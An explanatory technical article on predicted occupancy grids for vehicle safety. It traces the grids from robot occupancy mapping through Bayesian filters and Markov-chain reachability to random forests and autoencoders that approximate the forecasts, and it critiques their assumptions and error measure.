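# Predicted occupancy grids: forecasting where traffic will be, rating how dangerous a scene is, and choosing a safe path

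## What is a predicted occupancy grid, and what is it for?

A predicted occupancy grid is a map of a piece of road at one moment in the near future. A computer divides the road surface into small cells and stores in each one the probability that a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian will be there at that moment. A forecast consists of several such maps, for example for half a second, one second and two seconds ahead. Engineers developed these grids for systems that brake or steer a car to prevent a collision, and researchers use the same kind of forecast in work on automated driving.

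An emergency braking system has to judge whether another road user and the ego vehicle (the one running the system) are about to be in the same place at the same time. The easiest way is to extrapolate the other car's path from its present speed, acceleration and rate of turn. Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier (2014), in *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles*, say that such purely physical models are useful for predicting less than a second ahead. Nadarajan and Botsch (2025), in *Probability Estimation for Predicted-Occupancy Grids in Vehicle Safety Applications*, a 2016 conference paper put online in 2025, give about the same figure.

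An example shows why the limit falls there. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, and its driver may either keep that speed or brake at 9 m/s², the hardest braking Nadarajan and Botsch allow for. After half a second, the two possible positions are 1.1 metres apart. After one second the gap is 4.5 metres, about the length of a car. After two seconds it is 17 metres, and the braking car has already stopped. By then the car's initial speed matters much less than what the driver has decided to do, which depends on the junction ahead, the traffic rules and the other drivers. Lefèvre and colleagues therefore distinguish between models that first estimate which manoeuvre a driver intends and models that also let one vehicle's manoeuvre depend on another's. With either kind, a forecast more than a second ahead has to include several possible futures, some more likely than others, so it needs a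 way to store them all.

### The occupancy grid and its moving successors

Occupancy grids came from work on indoor robots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984*, the university's robot laboratory had acquired a very cheap sonar rangefinder, which Polaroid had developed for focusing cameras. Its beam was 30 degrees wide, so an echo gave the distance to an obstacle but only a vague direction. The laboratory therefore mapped locations instead of looking for objects. It divided the robot's surroundings into cells and recorded the evidence for or against something being in each one. *Robot Evidence Grids* (Martin and Moravec, 1996) dates the idea to 1983, and the classic overview is *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation* (Elfes, 1989).

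In an occupancy grid each cell is either occupied or empty, and the map holds the probability of "occupied". Elfes (2013), in *Occupancy Grids*, a paper written in 1990, works through the case of a perfect range sensor. The cells in front of the measured distance get 0, the cell at that distance gets 1, and everything behind it gets 1/2, which means "not seen". Real sensors are noisy, so the map combines many readings by Bayes' rule. If a cell's present probability is *p*, and a new reading is α times as likely when the cell is occupied as when it is empty, the new probability is

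αp / (αp + 1 − p).

With α = 4, a cell that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.8 after one reading and to 0.94 after two.

This rule treats each cell independently, which is a large simplification. Elfes points out that a map of *m* × *m* cells has 2^(m²) possible configurations. For 80 × 80 cells, that number has 1,927 digits, and no computer can store a probability for each configuration. Elfes defends the simplification by arguing that the states of different cells in general have no causal relation and that the resulting maps are good enough for the robot's tasks, though he concedes that recovering precise shapes may need more. His defence is weaker on a road, because a car covers dozens of half-metre cells and fills or vacates them together.

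The classic grid also assumes that nothing moves. After ten readings of the kind above, the odds are about a million to one in favour of a cell being occupied. If the obstacle was a car and it drives off, ten equally strong readings that the cell is empty only bring the probability of occupancy back to one half.

Coué and colleagues dealt with this in 2006 in *Bayesian Occupancy Filtering for Multitarget Tracking*. They argued that systems which track a list of modelled objects work quite well on freeways but usually fail in cities, where obstacles are too varied. Their Bayesian occupancy filter keeps the grid and gives it four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. Each cell holds a probability of being occupied and a distribution over the speed and direction of its contents. At every step, the filter shifts occupancy into the cells those velocities lead to, then corrects the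 result with the next measurement.

Storing velocities in every cell took a lot of memory. A cell whose contents might move anywhere within a neighbourhood of 30 × 30 cells needs 900 numbers for its velocity alone, most of them zero. *Hybrid Sampling Bayesian Occupancy Filter* (Nègre, Rummelhard and Laugier, 2014) kept an ordinary grid for whatever stands still and used particles only for the moving parts, which brought the average below two values per cell. Particles are sample points that each carry a position, a velocity and a weight. Later researchers usually call grids of this type dynamic occupancy grids.

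A dynamic grid maps the present while accounting for motion, and it predicts only a short time ahead. Nègre and colleagues ran theirs at more than 25 updates a second, so each prediction had to cover less than 0.04 seconds before the next measurement arrived. Nuss, Reuter and colleagues (2016), in *A Random Finite Set Approach for Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps*, compared four particle-based designs and found that all of them moved their particles in a straight line at constant speed. This is the same extrapolation applied to cells instead of cars, and it has the same limit of about one second.

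### One grid for each future moment

Nadarajan and Botsch, at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany, extended the occupancy grid to future moments and named the result the predicted occupancy grid. They lay a rectangle over the scene and divide it into a grid of equal cells. They choose how far ahead to forecast, called the prediction horizon, and compute a complete grid for each of a few moments within it. In their first experiment, the rectangle measured 40 by 40 metres and each cell was half a metre wide, which makes 80 × 80 = 6,400 cells. The moments were 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds ahead, so the whole forecast was 19,200 numbers. They calculate these numbers by listing many possible movements for each road user and giving each movement a probability.

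The forecast deliberately leaves out the ego vehicle, because the system can influence what its own vehicle does but not what the others do (Nadarajan, Botsch and Sardina, 2017, *Predicted-occupancy grids for vehicle safety applications*). The grid therefore shows only what the system has to take as given, and the system can overlay its own possible paths on it.

So what exactly does the number in a cell mean? The clearest statement comes from a group at Waymo, the driverless-car company. Mahjourian, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Occupancy Flow Fields for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*, define it as the probability that any part of any road user overlaps the cell at time *t*. In symbols, for the cell in row *i* and column *j*,

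Oₜ(i, j) = P(at time t, some road user covers at least part of cell (i, j)).

A cell counts as occupied if any part of any vehicle is in it. A bumper that reaches ten centimetres into a cell occupies it, so coarse cells make every vehicle look bigger than it is. The cell's value doesn't show whether the chance of occupancy comes from one car or from either of two. The value is a marginal probability, meaning it gives the chance that one cell is occupied at one moment, but not how that cell's occupancy is correlated with any other's.

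Some published grids differ from this definition in small ways that can mislead. Nadarajan and Botsch also assign a 1 to the cells along the road limits, which keeps a planner on the road but doesn't represent traffic. Mahjourian and colleagues merged three recorded time steps, spaced a fifth of a second apart in their larger dataset, into each predicted grid, so a cell's value covers a short window rather than an instant.

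Occupancy differs from the density of vehicle centres, which some tracking methods compute. Summing such a density over an area gives the expected number of vehicles in it, as Nuss and colleagues explain for the density they use, whereas summing the values in an occupancy grid gives the expected number of covered cells. For a single car of 4.5 by 2 metres, with a certain position and aligned with half-metre cells, the density sums to 1 and the grid to 36. A planner that mistook the density for occupancy would treat one of the cells under the car as dangerous and the other 35 as free.

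A predicted grid also differs from Elfes's map in the source of its uncertainty. In a map of the present, an occupancy probability of 1/2 means that the sensors have not shown whether the cell is occupied, which better sensing would resolve. In a predicted grid, it can mean that a driver is as likely to turn as to go straight. No sensor can remove this uncertainty, because the driver may not have decided yet. Nadarajan and Botsch assume that the present scene is known from sensors, so all the uncertainty in their grids is about behaviour.

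### A road with five cells

Take a one-lane road cut into five cells, each as long as a car, and suppose for simplicity that the car always fills exactly one of them. It is in cell 1 now. With probability 0.7 the driver continues, and the car is in cell 2, then 3, then 4 at the three forecast moments. With probability 0.3 the driver brakes after the first moment, so that the car is still in cell 2 at the second and has only rolled into cell 3 by the third. The forecast is then:

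| Moment | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

Each row is one predicted occupancy grid. The car's place is certain at first and then spreads out.

Different situations can produce the second row. In the example above, the car is in either cell 2 or cell 3, never both or neither. Two cyclists at the roadside could produce the same row if one pulled out into cell 2 with probability 0.3 and the other, independently, into cell 3 with probability 0.7. Both cells would then be free 21% of the time and both occupied another 21% of the time.

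The same thing happens between rows. A less steady driver might continue throughout with probability 0.4, drive on and then stop in cell 3 with probability 0.3, and otherwise hesitate in cell 2 before catching up to cell 4. Adding up these cases gives exactly the table above. But this driver's car is in cell 3 at two successive moments 30% of the time, while the first driver's car never is. Calculating the probability of a collision over all three moments therefore requires knowing which driver it is.

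### Why not simply list the trajectories?

The obvious alternative, a list of possible trajectories, would have kept all this information. A trajectory is a path together with the time at which the vehicle reaches each point on it. The forecast can list a handful of trajectories for each road user, each with a probability. For the five-cell road, the list has two entries, "2, 3, 4 with probability 0.7" and "2, 2, 3 with probability 0.3". It is shorter than the table and contains more information. Mahjourian and colleagues call this format a very popular choice.

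A handful of trajectories is a poor description of a driver who might do any of a hundred slightly different things. A grid can represent any spread of possible positions, including two separate areas for a car that might leave a roundabout or stay in it. It represents a car and a truck with a trailer in the same way, and its size stays the same whether the scene contains three road users or thirty. A grid can also hold some probability at the edge of a parked van for someone the sensors have not yet detected, who would have no entry in a list of road users.

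A similar trade-off exists for maps of the present. Wessner (2023) notes in *Grid-based sensor data fusion for static and dynamic environment perception* that most current driving functions take as input a list of moving objects, an outline of the free space, or both. These are compact enough for the slow data links inside a car, but they simplify the surroundings. The list and the outline can also be inconsistent if separate processes produce them. For example, the list may place a moving car where the outline marks free space.

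Mahjourian and colleagues acknowledge that a grid loses the identity of the road users, and that there is no obvious way to read motion off a series of snapshots or to fill in what happens between them. Their remedy is to store a motion vector in each cell as well, which they call occupancy flow. They count it as an advantage that a grid models road users jointly, whereas a trajectory list treats each one separately. This is true within a single cell, where the number covers everyone who might be in it, but not across cells, as the two cyclists show.

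Nadarajan and Botsch had three uses in mind for predicted occupancy grids. A system could look for a path that runs only through cells with a very low probability of being occupied. It could also score how dangerous the scene is and trigger the brakes when the score gets high. And since engineers cannot test a safety system in every conceivable situation, they could group scenes by how they are likely to develop and test one from each group. Sebastian Sardina of RMIT in Melbourne joined them for the 2017 paper and for *Machine Learning Architectures for the Estimation of Predicted Occupancy Grids* (Nadarajan, Botsch and Sardina, 2025), which first came out in 2018 and is aimed at the same applications.

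The idea is more widespread than the name "predicted occupancy grid". Work of this kind is usually called "occupancy prediction" or "occupancy forecasting", and Mahjourian and colleagues refer only to occupancy grids at future time steps. Their grids cover 80 by 80 metres in 20-centimetre cells, with separate grids for vehicles and pedestrians, and extend six seconds ahead. The number in each cell has the same meaning as in the Ingolstadt work.

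## How is a grid calculated from assumptions about what drivers may do?

To fill in a predicted grid, engineers have to decide what each driver might do and how likely each option is. Nadarajan and Botsch list the possible manoeuvres for every road user, vary the way the driver might carry out each one, and simulate the vehicle's movement for every variation. Each simulated movement, together with its probability, is called a motion hypothesis. For each cell, they add up the probabilities of the hypotheses that cover it.

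### From manoeuvres to trajectories

The main hypotheses are manoeuvres, such as following the lane, changing lane or turning right. Rules based on expert knowledge give each manoeuvre a probability, and the probabilities for each road user sum to one. They depend on the road layout, the traffic regulations, and the position, speed, heading and acceleration of every road user in the scene. For example, a car slowing down near a junction gets a higher probability of turning right than one holding its speed.

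Two drivers who both follow the lane won't end up in exactly the same spot, since one may brake a little and the other may drift towards the kerb. Sub-hypotheses cover these differences. Each combines a deviation along the road with one across it, both measured from the position given by the main hypothesis. Nadarajan and Botsch give both deviations a triangular distribution, so that large ones are less likely than small ones. The lengthwise distribution runs from where the vehicle would be if it braked at 9 m/s² to where it would be if it accelerated at 4.5 m/s². The sideways limits depend on the vehicle's speed, the edges of the road and a maximum lateral acceleration of 7 m/s².

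In the earlier example of a car travelling at 50 km/h, full braking would leave it 17 metres short of its constant-speed position after two seconds, and full acceleration would take it 9 metres past. If the triangle peaks at the constant-speed position, 65% of the probability lies behind the peak, because brakes are stronger than engines. The average predicted position is then 2.7 metres behind the constant-speed position. This shift comes from the shape of the triangle, not from observing how drivers behave.

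Nadarajan and Botsch treat the two deviations as independent, so they multiply the deviations' probabilities and then divide the result into *N* discrete combinations. With *M* main hypotheses, a road user has *M* × *N* motion hypotheses. For illustration, 20 lengthwise and 20 sideways steps would give 400 combinations, and three manoeuvres would then give 1,200 hypotheses.

A vehicle model turns each hypothesis into a trajectory. For cars they use a two-track model, which treats the car as a rigid body on four tyres. The inputs are the steering-wheel angle and the positions of the accelerator and brake pedals. These determine how much each tyre slips, and a standard tyre formula converts the slip into forces. The forces determine how the car's speed, direction of travel and rate of turn change. The speed *v*, for instance, changes at the rate

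(1/m) · (cos β · ΣFₓ + sin β · ΣF_y),

where *m* is the car's mass, β is the angle between the way it points and the way it moves, and the two sums are the lengthwise and sideways forces on the tyres. Integrating these equations over time gives the car's position and heading. For bicycles, Nadarajan and Botsch use a single-track model, which sets the vehicle's width to zero and assumes that β is small. Its inputs are just the acceleration and the steering angle.

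### Adding up the hypotheses

Each trajectory covers certain cells at each forecast moment. Let *r* be 1 if hypothesis *s* of road user ℓ covers a given cell at that moment and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the probability of that hypothesis. The cell's value is then

P(occupied) = min(1, Σ_ℓ Σ_s r_ℓs · p_ℓs).

For a single road user, the probability that a cell is occupied is exactly the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses that cover it, because the hypotheses exclude each other. A driver who turns right doesn't also go straight on. But a car and a bicycle may both head for the same cell, and adding their probabilities counts that case twice, so for several road users the sum is only an upper bound.

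For example, a car follows its lane with probability 0.7, and three quarters of that weight belongs to sub-hypotheses that cover the cell. If its other manoeuvres miss the cell, the car contributes 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. A bicycle covers the same cell with probability 0.6. The sum is 1.125, which the formula caps at 1, so the grid shows the cell as certain to be occupied. If the two move independently, both miss the cell with probability 0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19, so the probability of occupancy is only 0.81.

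Nadarajan and Botsch explain that the cap is necessary because several objects can move into the same cell, which represents a crash. In this example, the two events have probabilities of 0.525 and 0.6, which add up to 1.125, so both must happen together at least 12.5% of the time, however they are related. That is a high chance of a collision, unless the driver and the cyclist only pass within half a metre of each other. In most such cases one of them would give way, so at least one of the two forecasts is probably wrong.

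When the sum of the probabilities is below 1, it can be more accurate than a calculation that assumes road users move independently. If the car's probability is 0.3 and the bicycle's is 0.4, adding gives 0.7 and assuming independence gives 0.58. If one of them always gives way, they are never in the cell together, so 0.7 is correct. The two methods give similar results when the probabilities are small. For two road users at 0.05 each, adding gives 0.1 and assuming independence gives 0.0975. The results differ most in cells that several road users are likely to enter, which are the cells that matter most to a braking system.

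### Moving probabilities from state to state

Simulating every hypothesis separately takes a lot of computing. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2009), in *Model-Based Probabilistic Collision Detection in Autonomous Driving*, do most of this computing in advance. They assume that a vehicle will go straight on, turn left or turn right, and that it stays near the middle of the chosen path with a fixed sideways spread. They then only have to predict its movement along the path, which they describe by position and speed. In their examples they divide the path into 40 segments of 5 metres and the speed into ten intervals of 2.2 m/s, giving 400 possible states.

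They then use a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. For each state and each range of acceleration, they calculate beforehand which positions and speeds the vehicle could reach within half a second. If a quarter of that region lies in some other state, the vehicle moves to that state with probability 1/4. While the car is driving, the computer only has to multiply matrices:

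p(k+1) = Φ · p(k),

where *p* lists the probabilities of all the states at step *k* and Φ holds the transition probabilities. Althoff and colleagues call the result a stochastic reachable set: the region that a vehicle could reach, with a probability for each part of it.

Another Markov chain describes the driver's acceleration, in five ranges from full braking to full acceleration. Small changes in acceleration are more likely than large ones. With the example settings, a driver keeping a roughly constant speed on an open road has about an 87% chance of staying in the same acceleration range at each half-second step.

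Other traffic affects how likely each of these accelerations is. For two vehicles in the same lane, Althoff and colleagues simulate in advance what happens if the follower keeps up a given acceleration for a while and the leader then brakes suddenly. If the follower would hit the leader, they give that acceleration only a very small probability, kept above zero to account for inattentive drivers, and shift the rest towards weaker acceleration or harder braking. Each vehicle reacts only to the one directly in front.

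This method does not predict which way a driver will turn. In one example, another car approaches a T-junction, and the method assigns a probability of one to each of the left and right turns. This is cautious, but it overstates the traffic on at least one of the two roads.

The computing time grows in proportion to the number of road users. Following every combination of actions would take far longer, because if three vehicles each have three options at each of four steps, there are 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. Althoff and colleagues used a desktop computer with a single 3.7 GHz core to process ten seconds of an overtaking scene in 0.56 seconds, and seven seconds of a merging scene with three other cars in 1.31 seconds.

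The disadvantage is that the forecast blurs, because the method spreads probability evenly within each state. A car that has barely entered a 5-metre segment may be treated as if it were at the far end. *Comparison of Markov Chain Abstraction and Monte Carlo Simulation* (Althoff and Mergel, 2011) measured this effect by comparing five-second forecasts of a car's position with the result of ten million random simulations. With 5-metre segments, the Markov chain's error was about eight times that of a forecast from 10,000 simulations. With 1.25-metre segments and finer speed steps, its error was about half that of the 10,000 simulations, and it was still slightly faster to calculate. Both methods used the same invented driver behaviour, so the comparison measures only their calculation error, not how well they predict real drivers.

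*Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways* (2022) and *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) still describe the same pair of Markov chains, one for the vehicle's state and one for the driver's input.

### Interaction-aware prediction in Munich

Researchers in Munich have developed two methods called "interaction-aware occupancy prediction", only one of which uses probabilities. The other, described in Koschi and Althoff's *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* (TU Munich, 2017), first considers each vehicle separately and computes everywhere it could reach, without estimating how likely it is to go there. If one vehicle is following another in the same lane, the method then removes the places the follower could reach only by driving through the leader.

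This works only on roads with one lane in each direction, because on wider roads the follower can overtake. The benefit also depends on the acceleration limit. In one example, a car travelling at 28 m/s is behind a truck travelling at 8.3 m/s, and the ego vehicle is to overtake an obstacle in the opposite lane. With a limit of 8 m/s², the cut removes little more than the length of the truck. With a limit of 2.5 m/s², as on a snow-covered road, it frees enough space for the ego vehicle to overtake safely. Koschi and Althoff therefore recommend the extra step only when there is computing time to spare.

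*Probabilistic Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction for Vehicles in Arbitrary Road Scenes* (Zechel, Streiter and colleagues, 2019) also starts from what is physically possible, but estimates the probability of each position. Zechel's doctoral thesis, *Generische überapproximative Verhaltensvorhersage von Verkehrsteilnehmern für das autonome Fahren* (2022), supervised at TU Munich and Mercedes-Benz, gives the full account.

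Zechel considers the whole range of sideways movements that drivers use, rather than a list of manoeuvres for each type of junction. Each movement gets an "acceptance" between 0 and 1, where 1 means only that the driver has no reason to avoid it. Acceptance falls if a movement requires strong sideways acceleration, crosses a lane marking, hits a wall or conflicts with the movements of other road users. All road users, including the ego vehicle, influence one another. Zechel then converts the scores into probabilities and drops the unlikely paths.

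He based his range of movements on measured driving, in which 99.9% of drivers used no more than 28% of the physically possible lateral acceleration. In his test vehicle he allowed for up to 3 m/s², compared with 7 m/s² in Nadarajan and Botsch's work. On motorways, the resulting regions were up to 66% smaller than those of a forecast based mainly on physics, and 0.8% of vehicles left their region within 2.5 seconds. In towns, the regions were 49.5% smaller and 1.55% of vehicles left them. That rate may be acceptable for a warning, but it is high for a system that treats everything outside the region as free.

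The method ran in real time on a production control unit in a Mercedes test car, though at reduced resolution. To save computing time, Zechel also assumes that lateral acceleration stays constant along each path. A complete lane change needs acceleration to one side and then to the other, so no single path can represent it. The forecast still detected the start of lane changes. In a test with 79 cars that cut in and 475 that only passed, it detected all 79 cut-ins, on average 1.5 seconds before the car's centre crossed the line, with false alarms for 0.4% of the passing cars. Zechel chose the best warning threshold using the same recordings, so the error rates in new traffic could be higher.

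### Where the assumptions are weakest

The probabilities of the main hypotheses strongly affect the grid, but little evidence supports them. If the car in the earlier example follows its lane with probability 0.5 instead of 0.7, its contribution to the cell falls from 0.525 to 0.375. Nadarajan and Botsch rely on expert judgement to choose these values. Althoff and colleagues set their drivers' behaviour using simulation and rules of thumb, and Althoff and Mergel left the comparison with real acceleration data to future work. Zechel's measurements provide stronger evidence for the range of movements, but they don't show which turn a particular driver will take.

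Treating lengthwise and sideways deviations as independent is reasonable in ordinary driving. Althoff and Mergel justify this by arguing that drivers control their speed and lane position fairly separately. In an emergency, however, braking and steering both use the same limited tyre grip. Braking at 9 m/s² while accelerating sideways at 7 m/s² would take a total of 11.4 m/s², and even a good dry road allows only about 9.8 m/s². The assumption also gives a car that has stopped after 11 metres the same sideways spread as one that has sped up and travelled 37 metres.

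Nadarajan and Botsch's main hypotheses leave out abnormal driving, such as veering off the road. A cell that only an out-of-control car would enter therefore gets a probability of 0, the same as a cell that no car could reach. Althoff and colleagues switch to a model without fixed paths for a driver who breaks the rules, for example by driving in the wrong lane, but this helps only after the driver has started to do so.

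The Ingolstadt calculation is slow because it simulates a large number of trajectories, each with a detailed vehicle model. Nadarajan and Botsch report that it can only run offline. They kept the detailed model and used the finished grids to train random forests, a machine-learning method that can produce similar grids more quickly. Althoff and colleagues' model-based method was already faster than real time in 2009, so Nadarajan and colleagues were too sweeping when they later described model-based approaches in general as unable to run in real time.

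## How did the first learned models replace this calculation?

Nadarajan and Botsch ran their slow calculation in advance for many traffic scenes and trained a faster program on the results. In a car, the program can then predict the grids from the current scene without simulating trajectories. They first tried this in 2016 and developed it with Sardina in 2017 and 2018. In all three papers, their own motion model supplied the labels, the correct answers the program had to reproduce.

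### The augmented occupancy grid

A learned model of this kind needs an input of fixed size, but the number of road users changes from scene to scene. Nadarajan and Botsch therefore describe the present scene with an augmented occupancy grid, which has the same 80 × 80 cells as the forecast. Each cell holds five values: occupancy, speed, orientation, lengthwise acceleration and sideways acceleration. If a car is driving along the grid at 10 m/s and braking gently, every cell under it might hold

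[1, 10, 0, −1, 0].

An empty cell holds five zeros, and a cell on the edge of the road holds a 1 followed by four zeros. The whole grid holds 5 × 80 × 80 = 32,000 numbers.

Most of these numbers are redundant. The motion model describes a road user with six numbers (two for position, plus speed, orientation and two accelerations), so three road users need only 18. The augmented grid repeats a car's speed in each of the 36 or so cells the car covers. But the grid can represent any number of road users, and it uses the same format for them and the road.

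The grid also loses some information. In the 2018 paper, a stationary object has the same five values as a lane marking, so only the shape of the occupied patch distinguishes them. The cells don't record turn signals or whether an occupant is a car or a bicycle, although the motion model treats cars and bicycles differently.

### One random forest for each cell

A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about a scene, such as whether the speed in a particular cell is above 8 m/s. A single large tree tends to fit the quirks of its training scenes. A random forest reduces this problem by combining many trees, each grown from a different random sample of the scenes. Each question in a tree can use only a random selection of the inputs. The forest's prediction is the one most trees make or, for a continuous value, the average of their predictions. Breiman (2001),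 in *Random Forests*, showed that the error approaches a limit as the number of trees grows. The error depends on how good the individual trees are and how strongly they are correlated.

Nadarajan and Botsch trained a separate forest for each of the 6,400 cells at each future moment, so predicting three moments takes 19,200 forests. Every forest takes the same augmented grid as input. Each forest can output only values from a fixed list, so they rounded the model's probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If they rounded to the nearest value, a cell with a 12% chance of containing a cyclist went into the training data as free.

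Separate forests for each cell can run in parallel, and since the target grid consists of marginal probabilities, they could in principle reproduce it exactly. But they make poor use of the training data, because nothing learned for one cell carries over to another, even though a car obeys the same physics everywhere on the road. And if no motion hypothesis covers a cell in any training scene, all the labels for that cell are zero, so its forest will return zero in every new scene, even if a car is heading straight for that cell.

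### The first test, in 2016

Nadarajan and Botsch began with a single vehicle on a road and no uncertainty about its behaviour. They trained the forests on 300 scenes to predict where the vehicle would be one second later. This worked well enough that they moved on to a junction on a curved road, with two cars and a bicycle. They created 972 scenes by varying the cars' positions across a range of 10 metres, their speeds across 20 km/h and their accelerations across 2.5 m/s², with smaller ranges for the bicycle. They used 700 of these for training and the other 272 for testing.

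The table shows the average error on the test scenes, with cells grouped by whether the motion model had given them a low (0.25), middle (0.5 or 0.75) or high (1) probability.

| Probability in the model's grid | 0.5 s ahead | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.109 | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Middle | 0.294 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| High | 0.232 | 0.317 | 0.107 |

Nadarajan and Botsch conclude that the forests overestimate low probabilities by about 10% and underestimate high ones by 10 to 30%. For a braking system, underestimating is more dangerous. In one test scene, the forests returned zero at two seconds where the model had given a high probability. The low error for high probabilities at two seconds is also based on few cells, because the model rarely gives high probabilities that far ahead.

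The test scenes had the same junction, three road users, and ranges of speed and position as the training scenes, so the forests only had to interpolate between training examples.

In Matlab, the forests were about five times faster than the motion model. Nadarajan and Botsch don't give the actual times, so this doesn't show whether the forests were fast enough for a car. If the model took ten seconds, the forests would take two, and the forecast would be out of date by the time it was ready. The 2016 paper describes real-time computation as realistic if the forests run in parallel, for example on graphics processors. A project poster, Nadarajan, Botsch and Sardina's *Verwendung prädizierter Belegungskarten und statistischer Lernverfahren*, already lists real-time computation among the interim results.

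### An error measure that can favour the worse forecast

Most of a predicted grid is empty, and a forecast of nothing at all would be right in most cells. Nadarajan and Botsch wanted a measure that gives no credit for this. In one of their examples, the mean error per cell was only 0.0024, while their stricter measure gave 0.1094. All three papers print the same formula for it:

ε = √( (1/K) · Σ (p̂ − p)² ).

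Here *p̂* is the forest's value for a cell, *p* is the motion model's value, and the sum runs over all the cells. Nadarajan and Botsch say they consider only non-zero cells, but they define *K* as the number of cells that are non-zero in just one of the two grids. If a cell is non-zero in both, its error is added to the sum but the cell isn't counted in *K*.

Suppose a forecast is wrong by 0.2 in two cells that are non-zero in both grids, and by 0.1 in one cell that should be empty. The squared errors add up to 0.09 and *K* is 1, so ε is 0.30. A second forecast makes the same mistakes and is also wrong by 0.1 in eight more cells that should be empty. The sum rises to 0.17, but *K* rises to 9, so ε falls to 0.14, less than half its value for the first forecast, even though the second forecast is worse. If both grids are non-zero in exactly the same cells, *K* is zero and the formula gives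 no result.

The published numbers may come from a different formula. If each forest in the 2016 test returned one of the five permitted values, every cell counted in *K* would be wrong by at least 0.25, so ε could not be below 0.25. The example with 0.1094 would fit if 61 cells were each wrong by 0.25 and Nadarajan and Botsch divided by about 320. About 320 cells could plausibly be non-zero in either grid, and dividing by that count would match their explanation. The printed definition of *K* may therefore be a mistake that they copied into the later papers.

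Correcting the divisor would not entirely solve the problem. The two forecasts in the example would score 0.17 and 0.12, so the worse one would still have the lower error. A forecast with more non-zero cells has a larger divisor, so adding many slightly wrong cells lowers its average error. Dividing by a fixed number, such as all 6,400 cells, would put the two forecasts in the right order. The errors in these papers are therefore only a rough guide, even for comparing two methods on the same scenes. They can't be compared between papers, because the papers use different junctions, horizons and boundaries for "low", "middle" and "high".

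### Sorting the scenes, in 2017

Forests trained on one junction are of little use at another. *Predicted-occupancy grids for vehicle safety applications based on autoencoders* (Nadarajan, Botsch and Sardina, 2017) proposed a separate set of forests for each type of scene, with a classifier to choose which set to use.

The classifier first identifies the type of road. It turns the road layout into a black-and-white image, compares it with reference images of known types and picks the type of the closest matches. The comparison lets each pixel match one a few pixels away, so a junction slightly further ahead still counts as similar. To test this step, Nadarajan and colleagues generated 294 scenes with SUMO, an open traffic simulator, and sorted them by hand into nine types, such as straight roads and three-way junctions. On the 94 scenes they kept for testing, the classifier was right 93.4%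 of the time.

The second step uses rules to work out where each road user is in relation to the ego vehicle, for example oncoming or crossing from the left. It distinguished six such positions with 94.9% accuracy in 333 test scenes. If errors in the two steps are independent, about 11% of scenes go wrong at one step or the other. Choosing the wrong road type could matter a great deal, because the system would then use forests trained on a different type of road.

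Further rules select the road users that could come close to the ego vehicle, and the forests predict only those. The selection depends on the ego vehicle's intended path. In one example, the ego vehicle plans to turn right at a three-way junction, and the rules select only the car coming from the right. This reduces computation, but if the ego vehicle has to swerve off that path in an emergency, the grid may show cells as free that an excluded car is about to enter.

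Keeping a separate set of forests for each type of scene also takes a lot of storage. Even one set for each of the nine road types would mean 57,600 forests for every future moment.

Scene types can also come from the data instead of a handwritten list. *An Unsupervised Random Forest Clustering Technique for Automatic Traffic Scenario Categorization* (Kruber, Wurst and Botsch, 2020) uses a modified random forest to calculate how similar traffic scenes are, then groups them by similarity. The aim is to find representative scenes for testing safety systems, a use that Nadarajan and Botsch suggested for predicted grids in 2016.

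### Compressing the input

The other change in 2017 was to shrink the input before it reached the forests. Each question in a tree draws on a random selection of the 32,000 input numbers. Many of these are the same in nearly every scene, so the selection may contain little useful information.

Nadarajan and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a layer with fewer values. If it succeeds, the smaller layer must contain most of the information. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues introduced a version in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* that receives a partly corrupted input and must restore the original, so it can't simply copy. In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (2010), they stacked several of these networks, each compressing the output of the one before.

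Each layer computes

q = f(W · p̃ + b),

where *p̃* is the input with random noise added, *W* and *b* are the weights and offsets that the network learns, and *f* is a fixed function. A second, similar step turns *q* back into an approximation of the original input. Training reduces the squared difference between the two and needs no labels. Nadarajan and colleagues used three layers, which reduced the 32,000 numbers to 2,000, then 1,000 and finally 500.

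The compression preserved the scenes well. The average error on test scenes was 0.0143 per number, which looks small partly because many of the numbers are zero. But even if the whole error fell on one car's speed values, they would be wrong by only about 0.4 m/s.

To test whether this helped the forests, Nadarajan and colleagues simulated 2,850 scenes at a three-way junction with one, two or three other road users, travelling at 10 to 50 km/h. They used 1,950 scenes to train one set of forests on the full grids and another on the compressed ones, then tested both on the other 900. The forests now predicted probabilities on a continuous scale, two seconds ahead.

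| Input to the forests | Low probabilities | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32,000 numbers | 0.048 | 0.197 | 0.286 |
| 500 compressed numbers | 0.024 | 0.093 | 0.216 |

Compression roughly halved the errors for low and middle probabilities, reduced the error for high ones by about a quarter, and made training much faster. Error reductions of this size are encouraging even with a doubtful error measure. But Nadarajan and colleagues tested the forests on only one type of junction, which they chose in advance, so the results don't include mistakes by the scene classifier.

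### A trial with real vehicles

The 2017 paper also reports a trial at the university's outdoor test track. Nadarajan and colleagues randomly picked some non-critical scenes from the simulation, and drivers carried out the same manoeuvres in real vehicles. A local positioning system measured the vehicles' positions at the start and two seconds later. The forests, which had been trained only on simulated scenes, used the starting data to predict a grid for two seconds ahead. The vehicles ended up in the area the forests had given a high probability.

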